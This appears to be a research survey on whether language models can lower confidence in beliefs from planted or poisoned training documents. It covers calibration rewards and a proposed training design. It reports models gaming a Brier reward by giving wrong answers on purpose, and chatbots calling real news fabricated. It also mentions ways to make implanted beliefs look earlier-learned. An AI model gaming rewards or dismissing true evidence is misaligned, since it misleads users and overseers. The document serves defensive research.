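Finetuning worked best, but mainly on the task used for training. Training five models on examples of a task raised their accuracy on that task by an average of 32 to 53 points in cases where the answer should stay the same. Qwen3-14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on the task with three candidates. But training on that task alone added only 2 to 6 points on the other three, and Llama-3.1-8B got 10.8 points worse on one of them. The models may have learned the regularities of each task without learning to reassess evidence in general. Teaching the general skill probably requires training examples that vary in subject, format and the kind of support withdrawn.

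### Telling undercutting from rebutting

A model could avoid some of these mistakes if it recognised what kind of defeater it had received. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tests this with formal puzzles made of premises, rules and conflicts between them. A separate program works out which conclusions stand, so no human or language model has to judge the answers.

In one of the twelve tasks, the puzzle contains a claim that the evidence given for it doesn't support. The model has to find every point where the support fails and classify the attack there as an undercutter, a rebutter or an underminer, which attacks a premise. A recount that found only three documents about the toll would undermine the premise that there were twelve. Some puzzles also include a failed attack on the defeater. For example, someone might deny in a blog post that anybody planted the Harnwick documents,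 and the puzzle then includes proof that the planter wrote it.

The best model on this task, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, got 60.8% of the puzzles completely right. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model across all twelve tasks, got 57.5% completely right but scored 93.6 out of 100 with partial credit. A failure point earns credit only if the model also names the right kind of attack, so the strongest models seem to know the difference between undercutting and rebutting and usually fail a puzzle because of a detail. GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 64.0 with partial credit and got 20% of the puzzles completely right.

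These puzzles state every rule and conflict in formal notation, whereas a user who mentions that a web page was "basically an ad" supplies an undercutter without labelling it. The task also doesn't require the model to say how confident it should be afterwards, and a model could name the undercutter correctly but then lower its confidence by far too much.

Deveci and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, by rewarding it for correct answers. The share of new puzzles it got completely right rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks in which the model adds something to an argument to change its outcome. Its score on tasks that involve analysing an argument rose much less, from 16.4% to 26.6%. The training again carried over poorly to another form of belief revision. On Belief-R, a separate benchmark in ordinary language, the model almost never revised an earlier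 conclusion when new evidence required it, either before or after training.

### Copies and sources

A model that sets a source aside also has to judge how much support the remaining sources provide. Schuster and colleagues showed that repetition can overturn a model's preference for credible sources. In further experiments, they separated the number of sources from the number of copies. They gave models tables about fictional people, buildings and events that disagreed on one detail, such as a person's nationality, and measured how much the answer probabilities changed when they attributed each table to a source.

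When one table came from a government agency and two identical tables came from two social media users, the second user's table moved the models' preference by an average of 34 percentage points. When both copies came from the same user, the shift was still 30 points. But when the researchers showed the table once and named both users above it, the shift was only 6 points. The models responded to the extra copy and almost ignored the extra source, even though a second user who agrees adds at least a little evidence and a second copy from the same user adds none.

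The researchers then told the models to assess the credibility of each source and not to let simple repetition affect their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original preference. They got a better result by finetuning Gemma-3-4B to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and combining this with a prompt about credibility. This reduced the effect of repetition by almost four fifths, even for kinds of source not in the training examples, although the format of the questions stayed the same.

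Asking a model which source it trusts can also give a misleading answer. The researchers asked 13 models which of two sources was more credible, and compared the answers with how the models behaved when the sources disagreed. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the model's stated preference was the opposite of the one its behaviour had shown.

### From the prompt to the weights

All of these experiments put the evidence in the prompt, where the model can reread each document when it learns that one of them is bad, but it can't reread its training documents.

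The results for the two settings differ in both direction and size. On most of Park and colleagues' tasks, models gave up answers they should have kept. But when Slocum and colleagues told a finetuned model that it had learned something false, its implanted belief weakened only slightly. So a model that handles withdrawn documents well may still be bad at doubting what it learned in training, and only a test on beliefs from training can show whether it is.

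A model could try to turn the second problem into the first by writing down a belief and the kind of text it probably came from, then reasoning about both. This would help only if the model were roughly right about the source.

### Reporting where an answer came from

There is some evidence that a model can tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from its training. *Context or Knowledge* tested what determines a model's report of the source by altering the internal states the model had stored while processing the question and its answer. This changed both what the model reported and which source supplied the answer. The report therefore seems to depend partly on a trace of how the answer came about, and not just on a guess from whether the answer looks familiar.

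Training can improve such reports. In *Did the Model Use That?* (2026), a model learns to end each answer with a line that names any supplied information the answer depends on, or says "none" if it used only its own knowledge. The training labels come from interventions on the supplied information, so they don't rely on the model's own account. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) builds pairs of examples in which only one source is available, because when a fact is both in the prompt and in the model's memory, the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used.

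For the Harnwick date, all this would lead the model to answer "none". The model would be right that the date came from training, but it would give the same answer whether a historian or a propagandist had written the training documents.

Even within a conversation, models can lose track of who said what. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a memory test from psychology for six models from the Gemma and Llama families. For each pair of words, the user either supplied both or left the model to come up with the second. When the researchers asked about each pair straight away, the models always recognised their own words.

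When the questions came only after the whole list, accuracy without feedback was 76% for the user's words and 38% for the models' own, where guessing would give 50%. The models attributed much of their own output to the user. Telling them after each answer whether they were right brought both figures to about 57%. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 6, but after Ranjan and colleagues controlled for other influences, these ratings did not predict whether an answer was right. If a model can misattribute a word from earlier in the same conversation, its account of where it learned about a toll deserves little trust without separate evidence.

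### Traces of when a model learned something

A model's internal states may contain more information about where a belief came from than its reports do. *Fresh in memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) found traces of when a model had learned about something. The researchers finetuned Llama-3.2-1B in six stages, each with questions and answers about a different group of famous people under made-up names. When they averaged the model's internal states for the names from each stage, the six averages were ordered along one direction by when the stages took place.

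A probe could distinguish names in the first stage from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probe. Stages that were closer together were harder to distinguish. The researchers also trained a model to identify which of two stages a name came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time on names not used in that training. So a model can learn to report some of this information, although nobody has shown that models use it without such training.

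If a developer discovers that somebody tampered with the last stage of training, a model that can tell which of its beliefs are recent could link those beliefs to the bad source, which gives it a reason to doubt them in particular. But at 80% accuracy, that reason is weak when few beliefs come from that stage. Suppose 100 of a model's 10,000 beliefs do, and the model misclassifies 20% of those and 20% of the rest. It would flag about 80 of the 100 and about 1,980 of the other 9,900, so only about 4% of the flagged beliefs would come from the bad stage.

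The trace is also tied more to names than to particular statements. When every name appeared in both of two stages, with different questions in each, probes correctly identified which stage had contained a given question only about 60% of the time. Further training on a mixture of all the data removed even that signal. More training on one group made it look more recent, so a claim repeated in many planted documents might look recent regardless of when the model learned it.

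Knowing when it learned something would probably not help a model much with planted pages in a web crawl, since the genuine and planted pages are mixed together throughout training. It is more useful for implanted facts that arrive in one late batch. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise the possibility that a model that discovered one such fact could use the trace of when it was learned to find the others. They also suggest that researchers could develop ways to make an implanted belief look as if it was learned earlier.

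### Confidence in invented things

A model that can't trace a belief to its source may not be able to use its confidence to judge how well the belief is supported. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) tested four small open models on 100 questions with known answers and 100 that invited fabrication, for example by asking about people, diseases or citations that don't exist. The models' stated confidence was higher for their fabrications than for their correct answers. It scored between 0.28 and 0.36 at distinguishing correct answers from fabrications, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

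The spread of the models' token probabilities was a better guide, scoring 0.757. But it failed on citations because the models wrote fake references more fluently than they recalled real ones.

Stated confidence did far better on ordinary trivia. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested two model families on 100 questions and got scores of 0.956 and 0.937 on the same scale. The scores probably differ mostly because every trivia question has an answer that the model may have read many times, while half of the questions in the other study had none.

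An implanted fact differs from both kinds of question because the model has read about it many times and it is false. Asking the same question repeatedly and checking whether the answers agree may not expose it. In the trivia study, one model repeated its wrong answer in all three extra attempts for four of its nine mistakes, and the other did so for two of its eight. A model with an implanted fact would probably repeat it just as consistently.

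### A test for selective adjustment

A developer can measure a model's confidence before and after telling it that its training data is contaminated. A drop in confidence means little unless the developer compares it with the effect of other messages, because almost any message might lower the model's confidence.

The test needs beliefs whose sources the experimenters know. They can implant some through planted documents, using both true and false claims, and choose others that the model learned from ordinary text. A yes-or-no claim such as "the toll ended before 1790" works better than an exact date, because the model's confidence should fall to about 50% if it loses its support for the claim, but close to zero if the claim is disproved. With an exact date, confidence would fall close to zero in either case.

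How experimenters ask for confidence also matters. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how a model internally represents its stated confidence and its chance of being correct. The two representations were weakly aligned when the model rated its confidence without solving the problem, and opposed when it solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. It is therefore safer to collect the answer first and ask for the model's confidence in it separately.

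*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides a usable prompt for this. The prompt shows the model a question with its earlier answer and asks it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without explaining. Each class covers ten percentage points, so a fall from 99% to 91% would stay within the same class. Asking for a percentage instead avoids this problem.

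The experimenters then give the model the notice and repeat the confidence question. The notice could be, for example, that somebody wrote all the training documents about Harnwick's toll to make models believe the claims in them. The experimenters can start a new conversation for each notice so that earlier notices don't influence later answers.

Some of the change in stated confidence will be noise. When Meyer and colleagues reworded the confidence question but kept the answer the same, stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. A five-point fall on one question is not evidence that the notice had an effect, so the test needs many questions and several wordings.

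Experimenters can measure how much of the fall in confidence comes from adding any text by using an irrelevant notice of the same length, such as one stating that the developer stored the Harnwick documents on a server in Norway. This comparison is necessary because Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, found that an irrelevant passage lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions from 85% to 71% and its accuracy from 67% to 53%. On a set of mathematics problems, an irrelevant passage slightly raised confidence, so experimenters can't apply one standard correction across tasks.

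Direct counter-evidence, such as an account book with toll receipts from 1791, shows whether the model can lower its confidence in the claim at all. If its confidence stays at 90% after it sees the receipts, its failure to respond to the notice about planting isn't specific to undercutting. If the receipts and the notice each lower its confidence to 5%, the model is treating a loss of support as disproof.

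The remaining comparisons distinguish selective adjustment from blanket adjustment, where a model lowers its confidence in everything it learned. They also show whether a model is simply deferring to the user. The table gives the result each pattern would produce.

| Claim | What the user says | Selective adjustment | Blanket adjustment | Deference to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toll ended before 1790 | Somebody planted all the toll documents | Falls towards 50% | Falls | Falls |
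| The toll ended before 1790 | Somebody planted all the documents about a lake in another country | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Waterloo was in 1815 | Somebody planted all the toll documents | Stays | Falls | Stays |
| Waterloo was in 1815 | Somebody planted every document about Waterloo | Barely moves | Falls | Falls |
| The toll ended before 1790 | "I doubt that", with no reason | Barely moves | Stays | Falls |

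A deferential model looks selective as long as the user is right, because it lowers its confidence in exactly the beliefs the user questions. Its deference shows in the last two rows, where the model has good grounds to reject the story about Waterloo, and a bare expression of doubt contains no information about the toll or its sources.

The notice about synthetic documents should lower the model's confidence in some true claims. The model should stay as confident as before about the date of Waterloo, but its confidence in a true claim it learned only from planted documents should fall as far as its confidence in an equally plausible false claim learned the same way. Because the notice doesn't identify which planted claims are true, a model that loses confidence only in the false ones must be using other information, perhaps general knowledge that conflicts with them.

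The comparisons can also separate the causes of a fall in confidence. Suppose every belief starts at 90%, and the irrelevant notice lowers them all to 84%. The notice about planting lowers the planted beliefs to 60% and unrelated true beliefs to 70%. Of the 30-point fall in the planted beliefs, 6 points come from adding any text, 14 from blanket doubt, and 10 from selective doubt about the planted beliefs. An experimenter who measured only the planted beliefs would have attributed all 30 points to selective doubt.

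The more credible the notice is, the further the model's confidence in the planted beliefs should fall. If the model's evidence gives the notice only an even chance of being true, its confidence in the toll claim should be 70%, halfway between 50% and 90%. Experimenters can vary the notice's credibility by attributing it to an anonymous user in some runs and to the developer, with supporting records, in others. If confidence falls equally far in both cases, the model is not accounting for the reliability of the source.

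The test should also include tasks that depend on the claim without asking about it, such as estimating the cost of moving a cartload of salt out of Harnwick in 1795. If the model's stated confidence falls to 50% but it leaves the toll out of every estimate, the notice has not changed the belief the model acts on.

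## Training and testing calibrated adjustment

Developers can train a model to judge its own beliefs better by scoring the probabilities it states against the truth. A badly chosen score can reward the model for exaggerating its confidence or even for giving wrong answers. Developers can also use a good score to test whether learning about planted documents has made a model's confidence more accurate or has only made the model more hesitant.

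### The Brier score

The Brier score of a stated probability is the square of its distance from the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. A model that gives a probability of 0.9 to a true claim scores 0.01, and one that gives 0.9 to a false claim scores 0.81.

Suppose a claim has a probability *p* of being true, given what the model knows, and the model states a probability *c*. Its expected score is:

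*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*² = (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The model can't change the last term, and (*c* − *p*)² is smallest when *c* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating *p*. If *p* is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.9 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty like this a proper scoring rule.

If the penalty were the distance from the outcome rather than its square, a model would no longer minimize its expected penalty by reporting *p* honestly. With a *p* of 0.7, its expected penalty would be 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

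Much current training rewards a model only for correct answers, regardless of its confidence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects this to produce overconfidence, and describes a reward that acts directly on the probabilities a model gives to the options in a question. When the model picks an option it gave probability *p*, the reward is 1 − *p* if the option is right and −*p* if it is wrong. On average, training with this reward changes the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the Brier score.

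### Rewarding confidence without rewarding wrong answers

A proper scoring rule can still reward wrong answers if the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. A model that gives an answer it knows is wrong, with a confidence of zero, gets a perfect Brier score. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that models learn to do this. When they rewarded a small Qwen model with the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell below 0.1% on mathematics and reading questions.

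The remedy is to add one point for a correct answer. A model that has a probability *p* of being right, and states that probability, then has an expected reward of *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². This rises with *p*, so giving an answer that is more likely to be right always increases the expected reward. In most of the experiments, models trained with this reward were about as accurate as models trained only for correct answers, and on one set of mathematics problems the reward made the model well calibrated.

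If the Brier penalty has twice the weight of the correctness reward, the expected reward is 2*p*² − *p*, which is negative whenever *p* is below one half, so the model does better to answer hard questions wrongly on purpose. On a reading task with some of the sources missing, accuracy fell with the doubled penalty from 21% to 10% on hard questions and from 63% to 53% on easy ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the combined reward is safe because the Brier penalty has an upper limit. The doubled penalty also has an upper limit, so a limit alone doesn't make the reward safe.

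Developers can also use a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives *c*, the model's stated confidence, for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. For a model with an 80% chance of being right, overstating its confidence by ten points lowers the expected reward about twice as much as understating it by ten. On easy problems from one mathematics set, the small Qwen model was right 33% of the time with this reward, compared with 53% when the reward was for correct answers only. That loss of accuracy counts against using the reward as a precaution against planted documents.

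### The signals behind trained confidence

A model that scores well may still have learned to rely on a signal that fails for planted beliefs. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict their own performance on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. Before answering, each model predicted how much probability it would put on the correct option, and it received a penalty based on the squared error of that prediction.

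Before training, the models' confidence estimates had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on categories of question that the researchers had kept out of training. Some of the gain may come from the change in measurement, since the researchers asked the untrained models for a number but read the trained models' confidence with a probe.

On questions similar to the training questions, the trained confidence followed accuracy, but on less similar ones it followed consistency, which measures how strongly a model favours one option, whether right or wrong. For example, a model that puts 97% of its probability on one wrong option out of four and splits the rest evenly has an accuracy of 1% but a consistency of 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

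When Qwen3.5-9B was trained on medical questions and tested on new medical topics, its confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The model was far too confident on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. In arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy. But when models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence went back to following consistency.

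Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect on its own an error that it makes consistently. A successfully planted falsehood is such an error. Ordinary calibration training would therefore probably leave a model confident in the falsehood, and the model would need outside information, such as a notice about its training data, to lower that confidence.

### Precision and doubt in a model trained on synthetic text

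Synthetic training text can teach a model to express doubt. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a training set that AI systems wrote mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. It contains almost 80 billion tokens of questions, reasoning and answers. One fifth of the questions meant to teach facts call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model trained only on confident answers would learn to answer every question.

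The researchers asked several models what they knew about 500 subjects from those articles and had another model check each claim against the article. They calculated precision as the share of supported claims among those the article supported or contradicted. A SYNTH model with 600 million parameters scored 79.3%. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on more than 200 times as many tokens, scored 65.7%. The largest SYNTH model scored 81.7%, slightly below two comparable models trained elsewhere.

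These results support the view that synthetic text can be an accurate source of facts. However, the checker treated each original article as correct, so a model that repeated an error in Wikipedia would have received credit for it.

The reasoning in SYNTH also contains symbols that mark steps as certain or uncertain. In the largest model's replies, the articles supported 50% of claims when most symbols marked certainty and 41% when most marked uncertainty. The gap was 4 points in a model with 600 million parameters, and there was no gap in the smallest model, which has 56 million. The symbols are therefore a real but fairly weak guide to whether the articles support a claim.

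The largest model also declined to answer about 67% of 600 subjects outside SYNTH, compared with 20% of those inside it. When it answered about the outside subjects, its precision fell from 82% to 62%. So it had learned to hold back on unfamiliar subjects, though not often enough to keep its remaining answers as reliable. It probably wouldn't hold back in this way on a planted subject, because that subject would be familiar.

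A related method trains a model to leave out doubtful claims. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, asked Mistral-7B to write biographies using only information it was 100% confident about, and none were fully correct. They then trained it on biographies from which they had removed claims, starting with those the model was least confident about, until the rest were accurate enough. After that, 23.6% of its biographies were fully correct. This method also has trouble with falsehoods the model has learned firmly, because the claims it is most confident about are removed last.

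### Why telling beliefs apart matters most

Suppose a model holds 100 beliefs, of which 90 are true and 10 are planted falsehoods. The table gives its average Brier score under four policies. In the last two, the model flags 8 of the planted falsehoods and 12 of the true beliefs as doubtful.

| Policy | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 0.95 in everything | 0.0925 |
| Blanket adjustment | 0.90 in everything | 0.0900 |
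| Selective adjustment | 0.60 in flagged beliefs, 0.975 in the rest | 0.0675 |
| Selective but too strong | 0.20 in flagged beliefs, 0.975 in the rest | 0.0995 |

Blanket adjustment makes the model perfectly calibrated, because it is now 90% confident in the beliefs and 90% of them are true. But this improves the score by only 0.0025. Using the flag improves it by a further 0.0225, nine times as much, even though most of the flagged beliefs are true.

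The selective policy's confidence levels are also calibrated, since 12 of the 20 flagged beliefs (60%) and 78 of the other 80 (97.5%) are true. The policy improves on blanket adjustment by separating less reliable beliefs from more reliable ones. For calibrated confidence, the gain is the squared difference between each group's share of true beliefs and the overall share, averaged with weights for group size: 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.9)² + 0.8 × (0.975 − 0.9)² = 0.0225. If the model flagged 20 beliefs at random, about 90% of each group would be true, and the gain would disappear.

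A good flag can still do harm if the model lowers its confidence too much in response. At a confidence of 0.20, the model rates the flagged beliefs as probably false when most of them are true, and it scores worse than if it had ignored the flag.

### A proposal for training

A developer could train a model to adjust this way by giving it many beliefs whose sources are known and rewarding it for judging them well after a notice about its training data. The design below is a proposal, and its parts have so far worked only separately.

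The developer invents many topics, such as a town called Harnwick, and records the true answers to yes-or-no questions about each one. An AI system then writes documents about them. For some claims, all the documents are honest and repeat a record that is right 95% of the time. For others, all the documents are planted and give an answer chosen by coin toss, so about half of the planted claims are true. The model trains on all these documents, mixed with ordinary text. Slocum and colleagues paid $80 per fact for their synthetic documents, so a thousand claims would cost about $80,000 at that rate.

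Next, the model receives notices giving a contamination share for a topic, and it states how probable various claims are. If every claim has the same number of documents, the share in the notice is also the chance that a given claim was planted. The best confidence in a claim made in the documents is then 0.95 × (1 − share) + 0.5 × share.

| Announced share | Best confidence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95 |
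| 20% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.725 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

The shares need to vary, and some should be zero. If every notice reported serious contamination, the model could get a good reward by lowering its confidence whenever it saw one, without using the figure. Some questions should also cover topics the notice doesn't mention, where confidence should stay the same.

The Brier score alone is a safe reward for these questions, because the model only states a probability for a fixed claim and has no answer to get wrong on purpose. Open questions, such as the year a toll ended, would need the extra point for a correct answer. The reward should depend only on the recorded truth. Agolli warns that a model rewarded for agreement between its answers and its self-assessments could learn to approve whatever it had concluded.

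Some notices should be false, and their sources should differ in reliability. Suppose the best confidence is 0.50 for a planted topic and 0.95 for a clean one. If an anonymous user says that a whole topic was planted, and such users are right 10% of the time and otherwise describe clean topics, the best confidence is 0.1 × 0.50 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.905. The same notice from a developer who is always right should lower confidence to 0.50. If all notices in training were accurate, the model would probably learn to obey them, as Jia and Wu's models learned to follow labels.

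The final test should use topics that the training documents covered but on which the model was never rewarded. Otherwise the model could memorise which claims were false. Some subjects should be very different from the rewarded ones, because the results of Yax and colleagues suggest that trained confidence may follow accuracy only on questions similar to those used in training. The notices should also come in new formats, because the finetuning by Park and colleagues helped mainly on the task used for training. As in the test for selective adjustment, it is safer to collect open answers before asking the model how confident it is in them.

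### Hedging, obedience and style

A model could respond to this training by hedging on everything. In the example with 100 beliefs, lowering confidence in all of them to 0.70 would give a score of 0.13, far worse than making no adjustment. An average over planted topics alone would not reveal this, so the developer should also score well-supported beliefs such as the date of Waterloo. The largest SYNTH model may already hedge too much, since it declined to answer questions on about a fifth of the subjects whose articles were the source of its training text.

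The opposite danger is that a user can talk the model out of true beliefs. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. With misleading material in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In one case, the model gave up a correct answer about a mathematician after other agents agreed on the same wrong answer.

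Beliefs held up better when the model had also learned related facts. In a test of the same Qwen3 model, accuracy fell by 17.6% for the beliefs with the best-learned related facts and by 28.8% for those with the worst. This gives a model a reasonable basis for resisting a false notice about Waterloo more than one about Harnwick. Xu and colleagues also trained a model to keep its answers stable whatever the context, which reduced the fragility of newly learned facts by about 30%. Applying that training to every belief could make a model ignore true notices too. The proposed design needs both true and false notices so that the model has to learn to tell them apart.

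A model may also learn to recognize the style of planted documents instead of judging their reliability. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) examined a simple classifier that distinguished real news articles from fake ones with a score of 0.98 out of 1. The words it relied on most included "said", "video" and the names of weekdays, which probably reflect how different publishers write. Removing the 1,000 most influential words lowered the score only to 0.93, so the stylistic clues were spread across much of the vocabulary.

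If AI-written documents were always planted and human-written ones always honest, a model could learn to distrust accurate AI writing and trust human propaganda. Having the same system write both the honest and the planted documents removes the most obvious clue to which are planted. The test should also include planted documents written by people and faithful AI rewrites of good sources.

### Rejecting real news as fabricated

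A model that has learned to suspect fabrication may reject true reports because they are surprising. In January 2026, after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked several chatbots about it. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* adds that the chatbot blamed the confusion on things like sensational headlines and social media misinformation. Perplexity also got the news wrong, but Claude and Google's model did not.

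Four months later, a user complained on a Microsoft forum that Copilot still called the capture fake news. In Coleman (2026), *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, the user says Copilot dismissed the links and screenshots they sent from the New York Times and the Defense Department as not real. This is one person's account, but it describes an especially harmful kind of doubt, in which a model treats evidence against its belief as more fabrication.

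In both cases, the models most likely denied the event because they relied on training text from before it. Nothing suggests that training about synthetic text caused the denials. But a model that has learned a lot about misinformation can easily dismiss any report that conflicts with its training data as false, and training it to doubt could make it do so more often.

Models can also discredit real evidence without calling it fake. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1493* concerns an authentic photograph of graves for victims of a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Gemini and Grok reportedly said it showed an unrelated disaster in Turkey or Indonesia.

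Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, showed four models passages of recent news one at a time and asked whether each was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the fabricated passages but also 46% of the genuine ones. At these rates, if one passage in a hundred were fabricated, only about 2% of the flagged passages would be fabricated.

The same passages had a very different effect when the models were forecasting stock prices. Adding a fabricated article reversed 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way, and the models' written reasons rarely questioned the article. The models were therefore too suspicious when asked about fabrication and too trusting when they weren't. The strongest combination of defences added to the forecasting system also discarded 39% of the genuine news and changed 29% of decisions when there was no attack.

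The models were much better at telling real passages from fake ones when they were told how many were fake. Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one passage in a set of five was fabricated, which amounts to an accurate contamination share of 20%, and the models identified it 94% of the time. This is encouraging for the proposed training, in which models are also told the contamination share. However, these models had all five passages in context, while a model judging what it learned in training does not.

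Developers can check for excessive doubt by measuring how often a model calls real articles fake. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) describes how to do this separately for entertainment and hard news, since an overall average could hide a problem with one subject. A developer could add articles about true but surprising events from after the model's training ended, and run the test before and after teaching the model to adjust its confidence. If the model then calls more real articles fake and catches no more fabricated ones, the training has made it worse.
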